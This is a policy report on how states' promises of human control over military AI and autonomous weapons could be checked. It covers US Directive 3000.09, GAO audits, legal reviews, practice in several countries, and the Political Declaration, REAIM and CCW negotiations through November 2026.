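Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, wants states to borrow from the Vienna Document, a European agreement whose current version dates from 2011. They would exchange information about their military AI budgets and research, the weapons into which they have built AI, and any new doctrine on its use. They would also share details of incidents, including the place, the type of weapon and what went wrong, and would demonstrate new types of AI-equipped weapons to other states' representatives. Governments could ask one another for clarification. Miotto proposes that states do this voluntarily because he considers a formal update of the Vienna Document unlikely while Russia's war in Ukraine continues.

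He leaves out the software on purpose. A state that described its AI's weaknesses would help its enemies, and experts are not sure how to test such systems reliably anyway. He argues that neighbours may care more about why a state has sent an AI-guided drone to their border than about how well the drone's software works. That is convincing if the aim is to avoid an accidental war. But a promise of human control depends on software and settings, and the host would control both during a demonstration.

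Shoker and colleagues concentrate on large general-purpose models, most of which come from companies, and they include disclosures about software. They suggest that developers provide system cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails, and share test data, test results and incident reports. They argue that safety research is largely separate from performance research, so developers can share their safety research and keep their performance research private. This is harder with weapons, because a table showing when a drone mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle would help both a safety researcher and an enemy who wanted to hide armoured vehicles.

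Puscas drew up a list of possible measures and presented it to officials from a selected group of states at a workshop in May 2024. They scored each measure from 1 to 4, once for how politically acceptable it was and once for how much good it would do. The table gives the average scores for some of the measures.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
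| Publish lessons from testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular talks between armed forces on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for the riskiest uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how the state conducts legal reviews | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Set up a UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

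The officials preferred measures that commit a state to little. A national strategy, which they found the most acceptable, would prove almost nothing about what drone crews do. They found publishing how legal reviews work less acceptable than paying to train other countries' reviewers, which scored 3.3. Puscas suggests that states may be reluctant to reveal their own procedures. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little in such a small and unrepresentative group, and the officials were judging which measures would build confidence, not which would expose cheating.

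Under the proposal on legal reviews, a state could also comply while disclosing little. It would publish general information about the review steps and the departments involved, and withhold anything sensitive. A state whose lawyers approve everything could publish the same page as a state with careful lawyers. A list of the weapons reviewed, or the number that the lawyers rejected or sent back for changes, would be more informative because others could compare it with what the state bought.

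Puscas also describes a test that a UN expert group on outer space drew up in 2013. For each measure, states should ask who carries it out, what they do, when and why, and then ask the same questions about how others confirm it. Most proposals for military AI cover the first set of questions well but few of the second. The incident reports that Miotto wants are a partial exception. If a drone strays across a border, the neighbour has probably seen it and can compare its own radar data with the report. An admission of failure is also more credible than a claim of success, because a state has little reason to invent its own mistakes. But a report of no incidents would not distinguish careful states from secretive ones, since both would file it.

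Neither Puscas nor Miotto proposes that states report how many attacks their AI-enabled weapons carried out, or in how many a person selected the target. These figures bear most directly on a promise of human control, though states would probably resist reporting them. A treaty body that held sealed attack records could compare the reported totals with its register and ask to see a sample of the recordings.

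## How states implement their commitments at home

A defence ministry can only report what somebody at home has checked and written down. Five questions show how much a government checks and who could catch a false report: what the rule is, who reviews weapons against it, who can waive it, what the government publishes, and who outside the defence ministry sees the rest. The United States has put the fullest answers on record, partly because Congress demanded them.

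### The American rule

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This is a weaker promise than "a human decides on every attack". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. The directive also does not require anyone to control the weapon by hand. The judgement can come earlier, when a commander decides how, when, where and why to use it. A drone that hunts for tanks over a stretch of desert for an hour, out of radio contact, might therefore comply if a commander had chosen the place and time carefully. A foreign government verifying American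 compliance would mostly be checking whether officials had followed a procedure.

The procedure has two stages. Before formal development starts, two under secretaries of defence (for policy and for research) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three decide again. At the second review they must confirm that:

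- operators can exercise appropriate judgement with the weapon as built and with the training they get;
- testers have tried it under realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures;
- lawyers have completed a legal review;
- someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, its data or its use.

The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for new instructions.

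A drone with one setting that waits for approval and another that fires on its own needs this review, because the directive covers any weapon with an autonomous mode. A drone with no such mode doesn't need it, and neither do certain operator-supervised defences that fire only at objects, such as a gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship. The department itself decides which category a weapon belongs to, and the category depends on how it intends to use the weapon. Its officials are supposed to document each decision that a weapon needs no senior review, and an auditor could check those records. Commanders may not modify or use a weapon outside its category without approval, but if a unit changed a setting in the field, only its own chain of command would enforce that rule.

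The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The armed services must still carry out a legal review, because the waiver clause does not apply to the part of the directive that requires it.

Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. It also found that the 2023 text did not radically change the original 2012 policy. Its objection is to what the directive permits, so even an honest review would not resolve it.

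### A revision that has not appeared

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required him to review it every year afterwards. No new version was public by early December, so outsiders can still hold the department only to the 2023 text. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, the memorandum also keeps commanders at every level personally accountable and provides for a classified annex. Part of American policy on military AI may therefore be secret, as well as the practice.

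The department has meanwhile moved quickly to expand its drone forces. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a leaked plan for it to start work by October 2027. The command would buy weapons as well as use them, and officials want Congress to grant it powers like those of a military service. If Congress does not act, they write, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has. Congress could ask how the command will apply the directive in return for granting the new powers, but the plan shows that the department does not expect to wait for Congress.

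### Software that picks targets

The directive concerns weapons, but much of the AI in American targeting is in software not usually called a weapon. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that this software can select targets and direct forces in the way the directive describes, while officials still apply the directive to drones and missiles. The paper recommends extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover such software.

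Even the wider definition would not have covered the system behind the Minab strike, because people approved the targets there, however little they checked them. It would matter once software starts to pass targets to weapons on its own. The institute thinks the United States should experiment with autonomy sooner, and wants the definition settled so that the rules keep pace. Just Security argued in July for a smaller change, saying that people confuse the existing terms for different degrees of autonomy and that the pending update could tighten them.

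The US military approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV that June. A human now starts each action, according to the new version, but in future there may be "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

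Both statements can be true, since one is about the present and the other about the future. But the public can't read the current doctrine, even though it is not classified. The newest public edition dates from 2018, and the military has revised it twice since, including in 2024. Anyone comparing American promises with American doctrine would be using an outdated document, and would know about the latest revision only because somebody showed it to a journalist.

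### What Congress learns

The Congressional Research Service lists three reporting duties that Congress has written into law since 2023. The defence secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. He must also send them a comprehensive report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The newest of the three laws requires him to notify Congress of any waiver.

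The department is still reporting on itself, but Congress can punish a false report because its committees control the department's money and can call its officials to testify. An official who hid a waiver would now be breaking a statute as well as an internal rule. If the annual report listed every weapon the department had approved, it would come close to the baseline that a useful declaration needs. But it covers only approvals and deployments, so a committee could learn that a drone had passed its review without learning how often crews let it choose its own targets.

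Little of this information is released. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, so outsiders cannot tell how many the senior review has approved, if any.

The committees also have many reports to read. The number the department owes Congress grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, cited in Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that he could load his papers into an AI system and get a draft in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. His office is among those that must approve an autonomous weapon before development. A draft made this way is not necessarily worse, but officials who spend less time compiling a report may have less chance to notice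 what is missing from it.

### What the auditors found

GAO does not have to rely on what the Department of Defense volunteers. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit, the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. A GAO study of other agencies noted that the department is exempt from the inventories of AI uses that other federal agencies have to submit. The public therefore knows how many uses the department reported but has no list of them.

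The auditors surveyed officials from ten projects, including ones that identify targets or process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Six had identified risks in using it in operations.

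These answers are fairly credible because they admit failure, but they don't show that any weapon broke the directive. The director of the review pointed out that the principles come from a 2021 memorandum, not a binding instruction. Some projects were also at an early stage, and ten projects out of 378 are too few to show how common the problem is. The survey does show that three teams could not answer a question that someone must answer about any autonomous weapon under the directive before the weapon reaches troops.

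Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office meant to help such teams had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The council where the services discuss such matters did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said that during that time they had faced problems that more collaboration could have eased.

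The meaning of "responsible AI" has also shifted. GAO notes that the department's January 2026 strategy calls for AI models free of usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications. A foreign government that reads "we follow our responsible AI principles" in an American statement therefore needs to know which year's principles are meant.

The US Department of Defense's inspector general examines the department from the inside. The inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* was made public with redactions, so outsiders can confirm that the evaluation took place but can read only part of what it found. That is roughly what they can expect from an internal auditor.

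The other internal check is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to Congress every year. Under Directive 3000.09 it oversees the standards for operational tests of autonomous weapons, and it must approve the test plans for major programmes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. Critics in Congress replied that a smaller office would find fewer faults. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO made 13 recommendations in December 2025 for modernising the department's testing, with the aim of getting weapons to troops faster.

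A test office collects data on what a weapon does when an enemy jams it, though it cannot confirm that a human decides on attacks. Without these data, the senior reviewers would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. The reviews have not necessarily become worse since the office was halved, but the cut removed people who could have detected a decline.

### Legal reviews

Unlike Directive 3000.09, which is US policy, the duty to review new weapons comes from international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid some or all of its uses. Military lawyers usually do these reviews. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects.

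The protocol has more than 170 parties, but only about 20 states are publicly known to have a standing procedure for these reviews, though others may review weapons without announcing it. The United States never joined the protocol, yet it has reviewed its weapons since 1974. Article 36 does not require states to publish the results, and governments generally don't, because a review contains legal advice and can describe a weapon's weaknesses.

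Software updates complicate legal reviews, as they do inspections, because lawyers designed the reviews for rifles and shells, which stay the same for decades. Some programs could keep learning from new data after the army fields them. Lawyers would have to review every version or decide which changes matter. The American directive takes the second approach, requiring a new senior review if the algorithms, targets or surroundings differ so much from those in the approved version that the approval no longer covers them.

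Many small updates can escape such a test. Suppose, to take invented figures, that each update changes how the program classifies one object in a hundred, chosen at random. No lawyer would call that substantial. After 50 updates the share of objects that the program has reclassified at least once would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

The fiftieth version could then differ greatly from the one lawyers approved, even if it barely differs from the forty-ninth. A state could avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one lawyers reviewed, rather than with the version just before it.

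Lawyers also need evidence that they can interpret. A program might recognise tanks reliably in a European summer but confuse them with buses in snow, so the lawyers' judgement depends on test results for the places where the army means to use it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a UNIDIR road map by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, recommends repeating legal reviews throughout a system's life, along with ethics boards and clear lines of accountability.

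Repeated reviews take time, and armed forces are trying to shorten them. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces an American announcement about weapons that shoot down drones. Under the announced rules, lawyers should generally finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of getting the information they need. Officials who refuse to let a unit use one must give their reasons in writing, and must treat delay as a risk in itself. These rules may be sensible for weapons that fire only at drones over the army's own bases. But the directive exempts supervised defences of bases from senior review, so for some of these weapons the lawyers' ten-day review may be the main legal check. If a weapon's software changes weekly, at least one new version would come out during a ten-day review.

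### Australia and Britain

Australia has done more than most states to show others how it reviews weapons. It described its procedure in a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, and a year later set out what it calls a system of control. It says lawful use depends on a series of measures, from legal review and testing through training and rules of engagement to an evaluation after the attack. The Australian government has used this to argue that existing law can govern autonomous weapons. Campaigners for a treaty answer that national controls are only as reliable as the state applying them, and that other states can't inspect any of them.

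The Australian government also brings reviewers from different countries together. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records the third expert meeting, held in Geneva on 10 and 11 March 2025 after two in Sydney. On the first day, government experts presented how their states conduct legal reviews, particularly of autonomous weapons and AI. Participants then discussed what the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society and academics were doing to support national reviews.

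The meeting's organisers published a summary of the national presentations, so outsiders can compare procedures otherwise described only in scattered papers. But participation was voluntary, and the purpose was to improve practice. A state with poor reviews had no reason to come, and one that came did not have to show a finished review. Such meetings could still make later checks easier. If reviewers from several countries agree on what a good review of a learning system contains, a foreign lawyer who is one day allowed to see a review file will know what should be in it.

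Britain's commitment resembles the American one. A 2022 policy paper opposes AI weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement", but it does not require a person to supervise every attack as it happens. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence turned its principles into internal instructions with JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. Each defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and refer the most serious ones upward. The ministry published the directive, so outsiders can see what staff must do, but it does not publish the risk assessments.

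The ministry also has lawyers who review new weapons. It has explained their procedure in public but keeps the results to itself.

Parliament has no equivalent of the annual American report. Members can put written questions to ministers, committees can hold inquiries, and the National Audit Office can examine the ministry's spending. In 2023 a House of Lords committee published a report on AI in weapons that criticised the gap between the government's aspirations and its practice and asked it to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon. The government declined. It had assured Parliament that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, but nobody can test that assurance without knowing what the government would count as one. The risk ministers run by misleading Parliament does little to deter such a vague answer.

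### China, Russia and Israel

China states its rules mainly in papers for other governments. In 2018 it told the CCW talks that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in a 2021 paper on military AI it called for weapons to remain under human control. Critics reply that the ban would cover almost nothing, because no army would want the weapons China described in 2018, which cannot be stopped once activated, kill without regard to circumstances, and learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that chooses its own targets but can be switched off would fall outside that description.

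China is a party to Additional Protocol I and has called national weapon reviews useful to some extent. It has not published enough about its own reviews to compare them with Australia's. Its armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and no legislature or audit office reports independently on their weapons. A foreign government that wants to know how China applies its principles has very little to rely on beyond Chinese statements and its own intelligence services.

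Russia also affirms human control and opposes a new treaty on autonomous weapons. It holds that existing law is enough and that each state should decide what form human control takes. In 2022 its defence ministry adopted a concept for using AI in weapons, which repeats these positions and names the ministry's own bodies as responsible. Russia says it reviews new weapons as Article 36 requires, but it publishes no results. In 2019 it also withdrew its acceptance of an international commission that can investigate alleged violations of the Geneva Conventions and the protocol, one of the few outside bodies with a standing right to make such inquiries.

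Outsiders know more about Russia's drones than about its rules for using them, because they can examine the wreckage in Ukraine. The analysis from CSIS describes the V2U, a Russian drone, as fully autonomous and free of the ethical or regulatory limits that Western armies observe. Somewhat inconsistently, it also states that nobody has yet fielded true autonomy from launch to strike, though Russia has come closest. According to the analysis, a typical drone attack by either side still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to strike. If so, human control over most attacks in that war depends more on the limits of current technology than on any rule, and it may end as the technology improves.

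Israel has used AI to find targets in Gaza and Lebanon. Its armed forces say that such systems help analysts, who must check for themselves that each target is lawful. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 cited six intelligence officers who gave a different account. They said that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, though they knew the program was wrong in about one case in ten. The army called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify militants.

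In both accounts a person approved the targets, but the accounts differ on what that person did. The army could publish its analysts' instructions, or a sample of approvals with the time each one took, but it has not done so. Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but its military lawyers review weapons and advise on targets. A parliamentary committee and the state comptroller can investigate the armed forces, but they do much of this work in secret, and foreign governments see little of it.

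### What suppliers know

Private companies now provide much of the AI that armed forces use, and most have terms of use. In principle, a company could notice a breach and say so. A dispute in 2026 tested how much this could reveal. The Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans. Hegseth insisted that the department be free to use it in any way it considered lawful. President Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that in October the company was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington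 to rehear its challenge to the label.

The public learned from this what the department would not sign, which is useful evidence of its policy but weak evidence of its practice. A ministry that planned to build autonomous weapons with Claude would have refused the clause, but so might one that kept a person in charge of every attack and did not want a company to have a say in its operations. Anthropic could not settle which was true either, because its chief executive did not know how the military had used the software in Iran.

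Suppliers now have less reason to speak up because, according to Small Wars Journal, the president's June memorandum requires the department to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the policy. The Vanguard USA describes new contract language that requires companies to disclose enough about their language models for the department to judge whether the models are truthful and politically neutral. The templates it describes do not give companies any information about how the department uses the models.

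A supplier has acted on evidence of misuse at least once, in Israel. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and, in September, cut off some of the unit's services. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. A few months earlier it had reported finding no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, while admitting that it could not see what customers did with software on their own machines. Microsoft could measure how much storage the unit rented, but journalists with inside sources found out what was stored there.

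Suppliers of drone software can see even less. Once a company has delivered a program that runs on a chip in the drone, it has no business records of individual attacks. It could learn something from repair requests or from the data that an army sends back to improve the program, but secrecy clauses would usually stop it from passing this on.

### The answers side by side

| State | Rule | Who reviews | Who can waive | What is public | Who else sees more |
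|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force | Senior officials, twice, for most autonomous weapons; military lawyers | Deputy secretary of defence, for the senior review | Directive 3000.09; no approvals, no current targeting doctrine | Defence committees of Congress; GAO |
| Britain | Context-appropriate human involvement | Senior officers responsible for AI; ministry lawyers | Unclear | Policy, JSP 936 and the legal review procedure; no results | Parliament, when it asks; National Audit Office |
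| Australia | Existing law, applied through a chain of controls | Defence lawyers | Unclear | The review procedure; no results | Parliament; the auditor-general |
| China | Human control, with a very narrow ban | Unknown | Unknown | Position papers | No independent body known |
| Russia | Human control in a form each state chooses | Defence ministry | Unknown | Position papers and a general concept | No independent body known |
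| Israel | An analyst must check each target | Military lawyers | Unknown | General statements | A parliamentary committee and the state comptroller, largely in secret |

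## What international bodies are told about military AI

Audit offices and parliamentary committees work for their own country. Another government would be entitled to question a state about its military AI only if states granted that right in an international arrangement. Five international arrangements now deal with military AI: the Political Declaration that the United States launched in 2023, the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, the CCW, the UN General Assembly's resolutions, and a 2024 statement on nuclear weapons by the American and Chinese leaders. None obliges a state to report how it uses AI in war.

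| Arrangement | What states promise | What they report | To whom | Who may question it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Ten measures for responsible use | "Appropriate information" on carrying them out | Nobody in particular | Other endorsers, in informal talks |
| REAIM document, 2026 | Principles such as human responsibility for AI weapons | National oversight, if security allows | Other states | Nobody has a formal right |
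| CCW expert group's text, 2025–26 | Nothing binding yet; the text proposes lawful use with human judgement and control | Nothing; exchanging legal review practices is voluntary | Other states | Other parties, with no procedure for it |
| General Assembly resolutions | Nothing beyond existing law | Their views, on request | The UN Secretary-General | Nobody; he summarises them |
| US-Chinese statement, 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing | Nobody | The other government, in private |

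### The Political Declaration

All ten measures in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* begin with "States should". States should adopt principles for military AI, take steps such as legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the applications with the gravest consequences, and reduce unintended bias. Their staff should take appropriate care and get enough training to understand what a system can and cannot do. The systems should have well-defined uses, testing throughout their life cycles, and safeguards such as a way to switch them off when they behave in unintended ways. Defence personnel should be able to audit how engineers built the systems.

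None of the measures requires a person to approve an attack. The declaration refers to "a responsible human chain of command and control", and a commander who sends a drone to search for tanks for an hour is part of such a chain. A state could therefore carry out all ten measures and still break a promise to have a human decide on every attack.

Endorsing states also say that they "will" carry out the measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do so. The declaration sets no deadline or format, names no recipient, and lets each state judge what is appropriate, so one page on a ministry's website would probably satisfy this commitment. The only passage about opening records to scrutiny, the measure on audits, refers to scrutiny by the state's own "relevant defense personnel".

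Even a well-informed rival would struggle to show that an endorser had broken the declaration, because almost any effort counts as taking "proactive steps" against bias. It seems easier to check whether a state has a legal review procedure, but lacking one would not clearly break the declaration, since the text mentions reviews only as an example of an appropriate step. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, makes the text sound stricter than it is. Its summary says that the declaration "requires" states to respect international law and "mandates" oversight and testing.

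States that had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy first met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which includes testing, Canada and Portugal led the one on accountability, and Austria led the one on oversight. Endorsers could ask each other difficult questions at these meetings, but the declaration commits them only to "continued discussions" and does not require them to answer or to publish the answers. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, not including China or Russia.

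US support for the declaration is now uncertain. The present administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn, but it is unclear whether the working groups still meet. The administration has voted against two UN resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons, and it did not sign the latest REAIM document. It opposes a binding treaty, and the Biden administration, which wrote the declaration, also preferred voluntary rules. The declaration depended heavily on the United States to call meetings and recruit endorsers, and no other state has visibly taken over that work.

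### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, which also invite companies and researchers. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short Call to Action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. The Call invited states to write national frameworks and principles for military AI. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action with more detail on risk assessments and human control. Sixty-one states endorsed it, including the United States but not China.

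Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 participating states endorsed its document, *Pathways to Action*, and this time the United States joined China in not endorsing it. According to Reuters, the document sets out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security".

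That last principle comes closer than anything in the earlier summit documents to a request that states explain how they check themselves. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also attributed the reluctance to tension between the United States and its European allies, which made some countries hesitant to sign joint documents of any kind. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", wanting responsible limits but afraid of limiting themselves while their adversaries did not.

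In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would be better off if both showed restraint, but each has a reason not to, whatever the other does. This better explains resistance to a binding treaty that nobody can verify than the refusal to sign in A Coruña, where the document was not binding and a state would have given up very little by signing. These explanations also come from participants, and they don't establish what decided the matter in Washington or Beijing.

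No permanent office collects what states share under the REAIM documents, and each summit has had a different host. The first summit set up an independent commission, which published a report with recommendations in September 2025. The commission could advise governments but had no power to ask them for evidence.

### What the CCW experts wrote

The CCW is the arrangement most likely to produce binding rules. Its parties adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, cites two as settled: international humanitarian law, which protects people in war, applies to these weapons, and humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. Another principle repeats the duty to review new weapons. None of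 the principles calls for states to report how they carry them out.

From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts tried to turn such principles into "elements of an instrument", leaving open whether the instrument would be a treaty. It met for 30 days in all. The draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), named after the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, shows how the group approached the four matters that bear most on verification:

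- Legal reviews: states should review autonomous weapons before adopting them, and again after changes that significantly affect how the weapons find and attack targets.
- Testing: states should test the weapons, including in realistic simulations of combat.
- Information: the draft encourages states to exchange review practices voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial secrets.
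- Compliance: states must have effective "internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law.

The draft doesn't say that anyone outside the state should see the test results or the findings of an investigation. The American inquiry into the strike on the school in Minab is one such internal mechanism. If it was effective, the United States could meet the draft's demand without publishing the findings.

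Some of the draft's measures for human control would be easier to check than "human judgement and control" itself. Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. A drone's flight log could show that it had searched for three hours when its commander had set a one-hour limit. But the draft contains no figures, so the commander could have set the limit at a day. Outsiders would also need to know the limit, as well as see the log, to detect a breach.

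#### What changed in September

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after a week of changes. In the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explains the changes he made on the eve of the last day. He reworded several paragraphs because states have different legal obligations. He also cut one paragraph near the end, probably the one on internal investigations, to its essence so that it would not interfere in states' "internal matters".

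In den Bosch also removed a whole paragraph. Austria regretted the loss and said the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Under the December draft's paragraph on manufacturing, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. They could keep a few for training and for developing defences, but would have to destroy them afterwards. In den Bosch said some delegations could not accept "shall" there because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that already exist.

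This part of the text was most like traditional arms control, with stocks to count and weapons to destroy. Inspectors would have struggled to enforce it, because they would first have had to agree on which weapons no army could use lawfully. Still, it would have given other states a reason to ask what weapons a state had stored. The rest of the text mostly concerns how states use their weapons.

Another change that may help outsiders concerns which weapons to include, a question the group argued about for years. A few hours before the adoption, in a session that the United Nations transcribed, In den Bosch said that the description depends on what a system "is capable of" and that the group had rejected proposals to go by the system's purpose or main function. A weapon that can select and attack targets without an operator would therefore count even if its owner always used it with one.

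Investigators who take apart a captured drone could then show that the rules applied to it, even without knowing what its crew intended. They would still need other evidence that the state had broken the rules. By contrast, the American directive classifies weapons partly by how the Department of Defense intends to use them.

In den Bosch also explained that if the people planning an attack pick out a particular formation of vehicles, they have chosen the targets. If they only name a class, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which objects in that class to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. Two identical launches could therefore be classified differently. The main evidence would be the order given beforehand, which is in the attacking state's files.

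#### How far the text commits anyone

Turkey's delegate listed the paragraph on legal reviews among several in the September text that use the word "must", and said that it only restated each state's existing obligations. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the treaty duty to review new weapons. The delegate also said that nothing in the report should require states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", and asked for this to go on the record. The statement does not bind other parties, but it shows that at least one government had considered technical access and ruled it out.

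Governments disagree about whether the central promise, to keep human control and judgement, is a legal duty. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) see it as an implicit requirement of the law of war, while the United States sees it as useful guidance on how to comply with that law. On the American view, attacking without such control would not in itself break the law, so proving that a state had done so might not prove a violation.

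The consensus rule helps to explain the text's caution. Suppose that each of the 128 parties had only a 1 per cent chance of insisting on the removal of a given sentence, and that they decided independently. The sentence would survive with probability

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28.

States don't decide independently, and most say little, but a long text still loses the sentences that a few governments dislike most. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. Switzerland called the draft on the eve of the last day a "minimum substantive basis".

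In den Bosch presented the adopted report to diplomats the following week. According to the transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, his long summary of its contents listed a description of the weapons, the law that applies to them, human control and judgement, ways to reduce risks, and accountability. He mentioned no verification body, no duty to report to other states and no procedure for one party to question another.

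The CCW's 1996 protocol on landmines already requires parties to submit annual reports, which the UN passes on to the other parties before a yearly conference. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have all joined that protocol. The reports cover matters such as training, mine clearance and national laws, and nobody inspects the armies that write them. Similar reports on autonomous weapons would be weak evidence of compliance, but the largest military powers could not claim that the CCW had never asked them to report.

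### What the review conference decided

The CCW's parties review the treaty every five years, and the conference that met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of civil society groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of that text in a campaign paper. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of the treaty's parties. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough.

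Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Russia delayed proceedings on the first day by objecting to the agenda, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), a report by the American public broadcaster NPR. The United States then proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines.

The delegates reached a compromise early on Saturday 21 November. A group of experts will have two years to develop an instrument and will recommend its legal form. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoni, says in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The agreed verb was "elaborate", according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament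 chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible.

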